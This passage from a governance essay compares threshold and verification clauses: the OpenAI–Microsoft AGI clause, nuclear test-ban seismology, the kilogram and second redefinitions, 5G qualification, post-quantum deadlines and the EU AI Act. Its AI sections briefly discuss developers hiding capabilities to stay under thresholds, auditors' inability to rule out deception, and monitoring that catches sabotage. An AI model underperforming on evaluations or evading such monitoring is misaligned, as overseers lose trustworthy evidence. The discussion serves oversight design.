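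A vague definition makes that worry worse. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) relays a report by The Information that an undisclosed 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. Accountants can at least use figures to argue about profit, but profit has little to do with whether a system outperforms people at most work.

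In October 2025 the companies added an outside check. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft (2025) published the same terms. They also made less depend on the result:

| Microsoft's right or payment | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032 |
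| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Use of confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft (2026) used the same words. Willison concludes that the clause no longer has any effect. The announcement doesn't mention the panel, so the contract may still give it some role, but neither the revenue share nor the licence for models and products now depends on a finding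 of AGI.

The panel served as the check on those payments for about six months, and neither company announced that the panel had met to consider a declaration. The episode can't show whether such a panel makes good decisions, but it suggests that two companies with good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake preferred fixed dates to the risk of a disputed finding. The Decoder pointed out that Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months before the companies based their October 2025 deal on it.

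The panel could verify a declaration by OpenAI but, as the companies described it, could not start the process itself. These powers suited the contract because they protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which would have freed OpenAI from payments. With a safety threshold, the developer more often has a reason to delay the finding, and a panel that had to wait for the developer's declaration would have nothing to verify. A safety clause should therefore let the panel open an inquiry on its own.

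### The 150-kiloton limit

Unlike a developer, a state judging whether a rival has crossed a threshold has a strong reason to look but almost no access. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons of TNT. Neither could put instruments next to the other's explosions, so each relied largely on distant seismometers.

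Analysts estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of the shaking that seismometers record, and the conversion depends on the rock beneath the test site. The rock deep under Nevada, where the United States tested, is relatively hot and absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore registers as larger at distant seismometers if it takes place in Kazakhstan.

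Seismologists have published relations for both places. One by John Murphy for Nevada, and one by Frode Ringdal and two co-authors for hard rock at the Soviet site of Shagan River, are

$$m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 \log_{10} Y \quad \text{(Nevada)}$$

$$m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 \log_{10} Y \quad \text{(Shagan River)}$$

where $m_b$ is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the deep Earth and $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.0, the two relations give

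$$Y_{\text{Nevada}} = 10^{(6.0 - 3.92)/0.81} \approx 370 \qquad Y_{\text{Shagan}} = 10^{(6.0 - 4.45)/0.75} \approx 117$$

An analyst using the Nevada relation would report a test with a yield of about two and a half times the limit. The relation for the correct type of rock would put the same test 33 kilotons under the limit. The Nevada relation would make any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons look like a violation.

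American analysts knew about this and corrected for it, but they disagreed for years about the size of the correction. Even with the right relation between magnitude and yield, the estimate has a margin of error. If the measured magnitude is too high by 0.1, a test of exactly 150 kilotons appears to be one of about 204.

What the government could say depended on the standard of proof. In 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that Soviet testing was a "likely violation" of the treaty, while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because one reader can see a few high readings as a likely violation, while another sees them as the scatter expected if the Soviet Union was observing the limit. The United States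 and the Soviet Union had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, so even a definite breach didn't have to lead to a finding of violation.

As a partial remedy, the treaty's protocol had from the start required each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which would have let the other side calibrate its seismometers. But this exchange was due only on ratification. The Reagan administration did not want to ratify until verification improved, so the two sides did not exchange the data that could have settled much of the argument.

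To resolve the dispute, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in 1988, with one explosion in Nevada in August and one in Kazakhstan in September. Scientists from both countries measured both explosions, and the experiment tried each side's preferred method. The Americans favoured lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened gave the yield without any assumption about the rock far away. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement.

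A new protocol in June 1990 let each side measure yield on site when the other planned a test above 50 kilotons, and inspect the geology for tests above 35. Setting the measurement threshold at a third of the limit gave inspectors a margin for tests that turned out larger than planned. The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed and about two months after the last Soviet test.

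### What outsiders can check in AI

Seismometers could at least record a Soviet nuclear test, but a training run sends out no such signal, and regulators mostly learn how much compute it used from the company that ran it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none has an independent technical way to verify a declared compute figure or confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

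Some checks are possible now. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in one set of tests. But nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who disguise their work. Cloud companies also can't see what their customers do on another company's computers or on their own. Inspectors can detect a large undeclared data centre by its heat, but they can't tell from power use alone whether the computers are training a model or simulating the climate.

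A counter built into each chip would be closer to the cable in the Nevada borehole. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that secure hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began today, regulators would wait five and a half to eight years.

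Test results are easier to check for released models, but a finding may depend on a version that is unreleased or has its safeguards off. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers do give deeper access, they can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

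Undisclosed models are the hardest to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could enforce a ban on certain AI research, a harder task than finding a model above a threshold. Scher cites an analysis showing that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

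Work on the largest models is easier to detect, because ideas that work on eight chips often fail at scale, and testing them at scale takes a data centre, which is harder to hide. That advantage disappears if a developer reaches the threshold with a small model or by improving an older model after training.

Scher lists 28 ways to look for violations, several of which don't depend on detecting computers. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010. Governments could also interview researchers, or require at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that no prohibited work is under way. A company hiding such work would then need more people to keep the secret, though the statement itself wouldn't prove anything.

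### Auditors and resident inspectors

An auditor with access to confidential information could check much of what outsiders can't. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading companies to move soon to the next level, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

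Under a threshold clause, it is harder to confirm that a model hasn't crossed the threshold than that it has. An auditor can confirm a crossing by watching the model pass the test. To confirm that a model hasn't crossed, the auditor has to know that the company tested its best version, tried hard to get a high score and didn't leave out a better result. That comes close to ruling out deception, which current audits can't do.

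Independence is a separate problem, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. They also recommend a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which does this for accounting firms in the United States. They call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on fees from the companies they check.

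An audit can become out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each conclusion and having the conclusion expire automatically when any condition no longer holds. A finding that a model is below a threshold could likewise expire when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

Evaluators who work permanently inside a company would notice such changes sooner. Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident evaluator at an AI company could see models before release and choose when to test them, so the developer would have much less control over when testing happens.

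But resident evaluators depend on the company for their daily work and may come to share its outlook, so the body that sends them should pay and rotate them. They also need a right to publish, because a company may want to keep evidence out of a public report, as Anthropic did with METR's. A clause could let the company keep the evidence confidential while guaranteeing that evaluators can publish their verdict and the standard of proof behind it.

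Even a resident evaluator sees only the sites and models that the company has declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with hidden sites by letting any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

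## How international standards bodies make change conditional on technical results

Inspection rules of that kind exist because a state may be hiding something. National measurement laboratories and makers of radio equipment usually want to show how good their results are, and the bodies that set their standards have made several large changes depend on those results. Cryptographers have mostly turned to fixed dates, because the machine that would make their standards unsafe may belong to an enemy who keeps it secret.

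### The conditions for a new kilogram

Until 2019, a kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder, the international prototype, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps near Paris. Measurement scientists (metrologists) wanted to define it through the Planck constant instead. Fixing the value of this constant from quantum physics would let any well-equipped laboratory produce its own kilogram. But they first had to measure the constant very precisely in terms of the old kilogram. If they had fixed an inaccurate value, the assigned masses of precision weights could have changed by about 100 micrograms per kilogram.

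Researchers have two good ways to measure the Planck constant. One uses a Kibble balance, formerly called a watt balance, to weigh an object against an electromagnetic force. The other calculates the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the spacing between them, measured with X-rays. The two methods share few sources of error, so agreement between them is strong evidence that both are right.

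The BIPM's expert committee on mass had published earlier recommendations on the change in 2005 and 2010. BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 14th CCM (2013)* contains the final set of conditions:

1. At least three independent experiments, including work with both methods, give consistent values of the Planck constant, each with an uncertainty of at most 5 parts in $10^8$.
2. At least one of them has an uncertainty of at most 2 parts in $10^8$.
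3. Laboratories have compared the weights used in the experiments with the international prototype as directly as possible.
4. Metrologists have validated the procedures for producing the new kilogram and passing it on to users.

Two parts in $10^8$ of a kilogram is 20 micrograms, and the committee wanted laboratories to be able to produce a kilogram to the same accuracy after the change.

In 2017 the committee declared that the experiments had met all four conditions, but the first condition, as worded in BIPM's *Recommendation 1 of the 16th CCM (2017)*, omits the word "consistent". In the same document, the committee concedes that the most recent results fail the standard chi-squared test, which checks whether measurements differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain.

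Two results available by the final deadline in July 2017 show the problem. The American Kibble balance had an uncertainty of 1.3 parts in $10^8$ and the international silicon-sphere project one of 1.2, but their values were about 7 parts in $10^8$ apart. The uncertainty of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.8$$

so the gap was about four times as large as its uncertainty. Chance alone would produce a gap that big less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

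Less precise experiments would have done better on this test. If both groups had claimed an uncertainty of 5 parts in $10^8$, the maximum under the first condition, the uncertainty of the difference would have been about 7 parts in $10^8$, and the same gap would have looked like ordinary scatter. The groups' actual uncertainties were far enough below the limit to reveal a disagreement. Anyone who writes a clause requiring both precision and agreement should expect this and specify how far apart the results may be.

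The mass committee recommended going ahead anyway, expecting the final value of the constant to be good enough for even the most demanding uses. CODATA, which calculates recommended values of physical constants, accounted for the disagreement between the experiments by multiplying their uncertainties by 1.7 before combining the results. BIPM's *Recommendation of the Consultative Committee for Units* also backed the revision, citing the mass committee's advice. The General Conference on Weights and Measures made the final decision. Each member state has one vote there, according to BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026). In November 2018 the states voted unanimously for the new definition, as reported in Next INpact's *Le Système international d’unités évolue, la seconde et l'UTC en travaux*.

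On a strict reading, the states redefined the kilogram with one of the four conditions only partly met. The mass committee could excuse the failure because it had both written the conditions and judged whether they were met. Anthropic did something similar when it declined to read "significantly help" literally. The committee's decision is easier to defend because the measurements were public, and the committee admitted the failed test in the same document and attached a remedy.

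BIPM asked laboratories that can produce a kilogram to use a shared "consensus value", which comes from comparing all their results, until "the dispersion in values becomes compatible with the individual realization uncertainties". After that, each laboratory can rely on its own kilogram. This condition is a governance threshold because meeting it changes whose measurement counts. The temporary arrangement was still in place in 2025, six years after the kilogram's new definition took effect, when BIPM completed its third comparison and determined a third consensus value.

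### Optical clocks and the second

Since 1967, the second has been defined as the time in which a particular kind of radiation from caesium atoms completes 9,192,631,770 oscillations. Optical clocks use light, which oscillates much faster, and the best are up to 100 times as accurate as the best caesium clocks.

The BIPM's committee on time has prepared more elaborate conditions for redefining the second than its colleagues did for the kilogram. *Roadmap towards the redefinition of the second* (2023) lists eight mandatory criteria that clocks and laboratories must meet before the definition changes. It also lists six "ancillary conditions", such as the availability of commercial optical clocks, which require only reasonable progress. An index tracks how close each mandatory criterion is to being met.

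The table shows four of the mandatory criteria. The numbers in the first two rows come from the roadmap, as quoted in *Validating a lutetium frequency reference* (2024).

| Criterion | What it requires | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Evaluations of at least three clocks using different atomic transitions, with uncertainties of about $2 \times 10^{-18}$ or less | Aluminium, ytterbium and strontium clocks claimed this by 2023 |
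| Validation | At least three comparisons between clocks of the same kind in different institutes, agreeing to within about $5 \times 10^{-18}$ | One international comparison has reached this level, while others disagree badly |
| Continuity | No jump from the caesium second | Largely fulfilled |
| Use in timekeeping | Regular contributions to International Atomic Time, the world's reference time scale | Not yet fulfilled |

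The first two rows involve the same difficulty as the kilogram. A laboratory can calculate that its clock is accurate to $10^{-18}$ by listing the known sources of error, but it may have missed one, and the only good check is to compare the clock with another laboratory's.

Two clocks of the same kind should tick at the same rate once physicists have corrected for gravity, which makes clocks run faster higher up. A height difference of one centimetre changes a clock's rate by about $1.1 \times 10^{-18}$, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Die Sekunde bleibt*. An error of less than 5 centimetres in the relative height of two laboratories would therefore use up the whole $5 \times 10^{-18}$. For this reason, another mandatory criterion concerns how well laboratories know their local gravitational potential.

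In October 2026, *International atomic clock comparison achieving 5×10⁻¹⁸ uncertainty* reported that independently developed clocks in Britain and Germany, linked by 2,220 kilometres of optical fibre, had agreed to within 5×10⁻¹⁸. The physicists believe this is the first international comparison to reach that level. Earlier agreement below 10⁻¹⁷ had almost always been between clocks built and run by a single institute, where shared methods may introduce the same errors into each clock.

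Clocks of different kinds are harder to check because nobody knows in advance what the ratio of their frequencies should be. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2×10⁻¹⁸* (2025) describes ratio measurements among three kinds of clock as meeting an important milestone for the redefinition. *Yb/Sr optical clock comparison at 2.08E-18 uncertainty over a 1350-km fiber link* (2026) reports a smaller uncertainty for a comparison between distant laboratories. But even a very precise measurement doesn't validate the clocks until a second group gets the same ratio.

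Different groups' measurements of the ratios between optical clocks often disagree. *Improved systematic uncertainty evaluation of the ¹⁷¹Yb optical lattice clock NMIJ-Yb1* (2026) reports disagreements of between $10^{-17}$ and $10^{-16}$ in recent international comparisons. The largest are as big as the error in the best caesium clocks, so a definition of the second based on those ratios would be hardly better than the present one. More comparisons would help to find the cause, but they are difficult to organise. *International Optical Clock Comparison Using the European Optical Fiber Network* (2026) describes a campaign in early 2023 in which seven clocks in four countries all had to perform at their best on a schedule fixed in advance.

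The criteria also can't settle which atoms to use. One option is to choose a single kind of atom, as in 1967. Another is to define the second through a weighted average of several frequencies:

$$\prod_i \nu_i^{w_i} = N \text{ Hz}$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the frequency of each chosen transition, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $N$ is a fixed number. A laboratory with only one kind of clock would need the measured ratios between its clock's frequency and the others. With two kinds weighted equally, an error of 1 part in $10^{16}$ in the ratio would make that laboratory's second wrong by half as much. A third option, fixing the mass of the electron, is impractical because physicists know that mass only to about 3 parts in $10^{10}$.

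One version of the weighted-average definition includes a threshold clause. The General Conference, which meets every four to six years, would adopt a set of rules in advance. The smaller International Committee for Weights and Measures could then change the weights and $N$ on its own, but only if the revision met a quantitative criterion for significant improvement. This would suit a field where the best clock keeps changing. The roadmap counts it as a weakness that this definition would depart from the principle of fixed constants, which governments accepted when they redefined the kilogram.

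In October 2026 the General Conference kept the existing definition of the second. In its Resolution 4, quoted in *Yb/Sr optical clock comparison at 2.08E-18 uncertainty over a 1350-km fiber link*, the conference noted "noticeable inconsistencies in some comparisons" of optical clocks. It also recorded that there was no consensus, and asked the International Committee to present a proposal and a date for the change in 2030. When the states met in 2022, they were already aiming for a redefinition in 2030 and hoped to have a proposal by 2026 for which atoms to use. Berliner Zeitung therefore overstates the delay when it presents the decision as the postponement of a redefinition due in 2026.

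BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures (28th meeting)* (2026) says laboratories could realistically fulfil the unmet criteria by 2030. In an abstract for *Special Session* (2026), Noël Dimarcq, president of the time committee, makes the redefinition conditional on both meeting all the mandatory criteria and reaching a consensus about the preferred option. The criteria can therefore prevent a premature change, but meeting them is not enough to bring one about.

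At the same meeting, states relaxed the threshold for adding leap seconds. Since 1972, timekeepers have added a leap second whenever civil time came close to 0.9 seconds from the time given by the Earth's rotation. They have added 27, some of which crashed computer systems. The rule was precise and easy to measure, but following it had become more trouble than the drift it corrected. International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds* reports that the permitted gap will be an hour from 20 May 2027, a limit unlikely to be reached for more than 1,000 years.

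### How a radio technology qualified as 5G

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) uses thresholds to decide which technologies enter a standard. Its name for 5G is IMT-2020, and in November 2017 it published 13 minimum performance requirements in a document called Report M.2410. They include:

| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Peak data rate | 20 gigabits per second for downloads, 10 for uploads |
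| Connection density | One million devices per square kilometre |
| Reliability | A 99.999 per cent chance of delivering a 32-byte packet within one millisecond |
| Interruption when a phone moves between cells | None |

A companion document specified how to measure each quantity. Evaluators could check some requirements by reading the design and others by calculation. For example, a technology that carries 30 bits per second in each hertz of spectrum needs about 667 megahertz to reach 20 gigabits per second. For connection density and reliability, evaluators had to run computer simulations using details the ITU specified, such as the layout of the base stations, the radio conditions and the traffic. Nobody had to build a network first, so the results showed what a design could do under standard assumptions, which may be quite different from what customers get.

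The organisations that proposed technologies submitted their own evaluations. About a dozen independent groups from different regions then repeated the work with the same methods. These groups were independent of the ITU, but some included companies that had helped to develop the leading candidate. Open designs and methods protected the process, because a group that reported a strange result had to explain it to others who had run the same simulation.

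The leading candidate came from 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations behind most of the world's mobile networks. It qualified easily, as did 5Gi, an Indian variant of the same technology modified to cover larger rural areas.

Evaluators disagreed about whether two other proposals met every requirement. One, from the European standards organisation ETSI and an industry association, the DECT Forum, was a package that used a successor to cordless telephone technology for dense networks of sensors and for very reliable links. The other was the Chinese company Nufront's own system.

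In July 2020 the ITU's working party accepted the 3GPP and Indian technologies. It treated the other two, the cordless technology and Nufront's system, as exceptional cases and let their proponents submit more material for another round of evaluation. The ITU published the first version of the standard in February 2021 without those two. The cordless technology passed in the second round and entered the revision of February 2022, but Nufront's system did not.

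This was a good way to handle an unclear result. The working party let the technologies that had clearly passed go ahead without lowering the requirements for the others. It could wait because delay mainly hurt the companies whose evidence was incomplete, and those companies were also best able to supply more.

Meeting the ITU's requirements gave a technology official status, but nobody had to buy it. The requirements covered radio performance but not compatibility with phones people already owned. Indian mobile operators objected that 5Gi, which had qualified, might not work with ordinary 5G phones, and its developers later agreed to merge it into 3GPP's specifications.

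### Cryptography and the attacker's abilities

Encryption standards depend on whether attackers have crossed a capability threshold. Once attackers can break an algorithm, it becomes useless, even if it still works exactly as it did when it was published.

Cryptographers measure how hard an algorithm is to break by its security strength. A strength of $n$ bits means that the best known attack takes about $2^n$ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977, had 56-bit keys, which allowed about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, spent less than 250,000 dollars on a machine that found a key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every possibility at a strength of 112 bits would take nearly two million billion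 years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the minimum strength of cryptography for federal agencies, and much of industry follows it. NIST withdrew the encryption algorithm DES in 2005, seven years after a public demonstration that it could be broken. It has also been slow to retire SHA-1, an algorithm that produces short fingerprints of documents. Researchers publicly broke SHA-1 in 2017, and agencies have until the end of 2030 to stop using it altogether, though NIST restricted some uses much earlier. Replacing an algorithm takes this long because it is built into software, bank cards and industrial machines that people rarely update.

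Quantum computers make such delays much more dangerous. In 1994 Peter Shor published a method by which a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and similar algorithms, which protect most internet traffic. A 2,048-bit RSA key has a security strength of 112 bits against ordinary computers and almost none against such a machine. Nobody is known to have built one, but an intelligence agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has one.

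The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the problem to an inequality. Let $x$ be the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the number of years needed to replace the algorithms, and $z$ the number of years until somebody has the machine. Some secrets will be exposed too early if

$$x + y > z$$

Suppose that medical records must stay secret for 25 years, that replacing a hospital's encryption algorithms takes 10 years, and that a machine able to break the current ones is 15 years away. If the hospital starts today, it will still send vulnerable records for up to 10 years, and the last of them will need protection until year 35. An attacker could read those records from year 15, which is 20 years too soon. If the hospital waited for the machine before starting, attackers could read new records as they were sent for another 10 years. To protect every record, the hospital would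 have had to finish the replacement 10 years ago.

As in the time-horizon example, the safety margin has to cover the time needed to respond. Here it also has to cover how long a message must stay secret, because changing the rules later cannot protect one that an attacker has already copied.

NIST's proposed timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable algorithms sets fixed dates, which would take effect without proof that an enemy has a quantum computer. NIST published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024 and proposed the timetable that November in a draft called IR 8547. Algorithms such as RSA with a strength of 112 bits would be deprecated after 2030, meaning that agencies could still use them but would have to accept the risk. After 2035, agencies would have to stop using all quantum-vulnerable algorithms for digital signatures and key agreement, whatever their strength.

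A threshold based on publicly known machines would have had two weaknesses. The state that builds the first powerful machine has a strong reason to keep it secret, and the size at which a machine becomes dangerous keeps changing. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to less than one million. A legislator who had set the threshold at 10 million qubits in 2019, to leave a twofold safety margin, would have set it more than ten times too high. A fixed limit on training compute has much the same problem, because better methods achieve the same capability with less compute.

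If a quantum computer that can break current encryption doesn't arrive until 2060, agencies that meet the migration deadlines will have spent a lot of money early. New algorithms can also be weaker than they look. SIKE had been through years of public scrutiny and was still under consideration at NIST in 2022 when two researchers broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Some organisations now run an old and a new algorithm together so that an attacker has to break both. For secrets that must be kept for decades, acting too early still seems a much smaller mistake than acting too late.

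### Which of these conditions AI lacks

The four clauses look like this when divided into the six parts:

| Part | Kilogram | Second | 5G | Quantum-resistant cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Precision and agreement of experiments | Mainly accuracy, agreement and use of optical clocks | Radio performance | The date, in place of attackers' computing power |
| Way of measuring | Kibble balances and silicon spheres | Comparisons between laboratories | Published simulations, calculations and inspection | The calendar |
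| Value | Three results within 5 parts in $10^8$, one within 2 | Several, including agreement within $5 \times 10^{-18}$ | 13 minimum requirements | 2030 and 2035 in the draft |
| Decider | Expert committees, then member states | The same | A working party, then member states | NIST |
| Consequence | New definition | New definition | Entry into the standard | Agencies stop using old algorithms |
| Revision | The mass committee restates its conditions | The time committee updates its roadmap | New requirements for each generation | NIST changes the dates |

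The metrologists and radio engineers had three advantages. They were working together toward a result nearly all of them wanted, they had agreed how to measure it, and they gained nothing by hiding a good result. A laboratory with an excellent clock publishes the details because it wants the credit, and a company whose radio design meets the requirements wants everyone to know.

AI developers compete harder than national laboratories do, but OpenAI and Anthropic both want common rules, and Microsoft's use of OpenAI's test code shows that rivals can share a measurement. Developers still mostly lack common test methods, since each company has its own tests and settings. This looks fixable, because the ITU's working party also began with competing companies, and it published its requirements and methods before it judged any of the candidates.

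A more serious problem is that AI developers lack metrologists' incentive to be open. A metrologist who hid an excellent result would only help a rival laboratory, while an AI developer near a threshold may gain from a low score. The evaluators would also need access to the model, whereas the groups that checked 5G could work from published designs.

Metrologists can also wait, because phones, banks and power grids work well with the caesium second. Keeping it until 2030 does little harm, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence before changing it. With dangerous AI abilities, as with quantum computers, acting too late is the more harmful mistake. A government willing to risk choosing the wrong date could follow NIST and set a deadline for every developer to comply with a testing standard, regardless of how its models score.

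The ITU's approach suggests another way to avoid the incentive problem. The threshold could apply to a developer's safeguards, such as how well its monitoring catches sabotage, instead of to the model's dangerous abilities. Developers who had to meet the threshold before releasing a model would want a high score and would have a reason to give evaluators access. Some would exaggerate, but outsiders can test an exaggerated claim by attacking the safeguard, which is much easier than finding an ability that a developer has chosen not to bring out.

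## When a standard gains or loses legal force

The ITU could recognise a radio design as 5G, but it couldn't make anyone use it. Few standards bodies can make a standard compulsory, but a legislature can, and it can later lift the requirement.

In AI law, the events that change a standard's legal force are mostly procedural, such as an official publication or a missed deadline. Legislators have also set technical thresholds, mainly for training compute, but these trigger legal duties rather than change a standard's legal force.

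### How a law refers to a standard

Suppose a law on public buildings has to define what counts as a fire door. The legislature could require doors to pass the 2024 edition of a standards committee's test. Builders would then know exactly what to do, but if the committee published a better test in 2028, the law would still require the old one until the legislature amended it. US federal agencies may incorporate a standard into their rules only by citing a specific, approved edition.

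The legislature could instead require doors to meet the latest edition of the standard. The law would then include the committee's revisions automatically, but the committee could change what builders must do without a vote in the legislature.

The European Union usually takes a looser approach. The law states a goal, such as holding back fire long enough for people to get out, and presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standard has met it. A manufacturer may use another method but must then show that it achieves the goal. The standard is legally voluntary, but many companies follow it because the alternative involves more work and more risk.

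### Harmonised standards and their replacements

The EU's AI Act uses this looser approach. Its strictest rules for AI products cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Under Article 40, a company that puts such a system on the market can show that it complies by following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A standard gains this legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that the standard falls short of the law, the Commission can withdraw the reference. Companies may still use the standard, but they are no longer presumed to comply with the law because they follow it.

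Publication can also change who checks a product. A company selling a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. If no such standards or official substitutes exist, it needs an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Omnibus, has a similar rule for AI inside products such as toys. Some manufacturers can avoid outside assessment by following the standards for their product, but only if they also follow standards or official substitutes that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This governance threshold depends on whether a document exists, not on what the AI can do.

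Article 41 contains another. It lets the Commission write substitutes itself, called common specifications, if two conditions hold:

1. The Commission has asked for a harmonised standard, and the request has failed. Either no standards organisation accepted it, or the standard missed its deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights.
2. The Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, and nobody expects one within a reasonable period.

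When both conditions hold, the power to draft moves from a committee to the Commission. Anyone can check whether a standard has missed its deadline, but the Commission judges what counts as a reasonable period. Article 41 also provides for reversing the change, which the invented hacking clause did not. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal its own specification.

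The AI standards were late even though the risk of losing control of the text should encourage committees to finish on time. No replacement was ready in time either. The Omnibus attributes the difficulty of applying the high-risk rules to "the delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance". A right to take over drafting helps only if the new drafter can finish sooner than the committee would.

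Developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. The original Act let the Commission give such a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a further legal act, which was one way to turn a voluntary document into a general rule. The Omnibus removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission must still publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

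### A conditional start or a fixed date

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and a year later to AI inside regulated products. By late 2025 the standards meant to explain how to meet the requirements were so far behind that companies would have had to comply without them.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025, would have made the rules' start date depend on a Commission decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months after that decision and to AI in products twelve months after it. If the Commission made no such decision, or made it too late, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

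The European Parliament preferred fixed dates for the sake of predictability and legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It adopted this position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The adopted law kept the Commission's two final dates and dropped the condition. The table shows the difference this makes.

| Rule | Stand-alone systems | AI in regulated products |
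|---|---|---|
| Proposal, if the Commission had confirmed support on 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Proposal, if it had confirmed support on 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Proposal, if it had never confirmed support | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The condition could therefore only have made the rules start earlier than they now will, which would have benefited the people they protect. If the standards had been ready in January 2027, applicants rejected by hiring software would have gained protection in July, five months sooner than under the adopted law. A conditional start also avoids forcing companies to guess what compliance means, as they must when a fixed date arrives before the standards do. The EU's standards had just missed a date set by legislators.

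Companies had good reasons to prefer the fixed dates. Under the proposal, a firm selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice to redesign, test and document its product. The adopted law gave it 16 months.

The condition was also vague, because the proposal did not define "adequate" and the supporting measures could include guidelines that the Commission wrote itself. The Commission could therefore have helped to meet the condition and then certified that it was met. This would have prevented a slow committee from delaying the law, but companies would have had to predict the Commission's judgment as well as the committee's progress.

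But the fixed date was less certain than it seemed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. A company that had trusted the date in the 2024 Act would have spent money preparing for duties that legislators then postponed by 16 months. Counting on a postponement would have been risky until the last few weeks, because the member states' governments approved the text only on 29 June, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

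This could happen again in 2027. The European Union states in the preamble to the Omnibus that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time, but the rules' start date does not depend on this. If the measures aren't ready, legislators can either apply the rules without them or postpone again, and companies know that legislators have postponed before.

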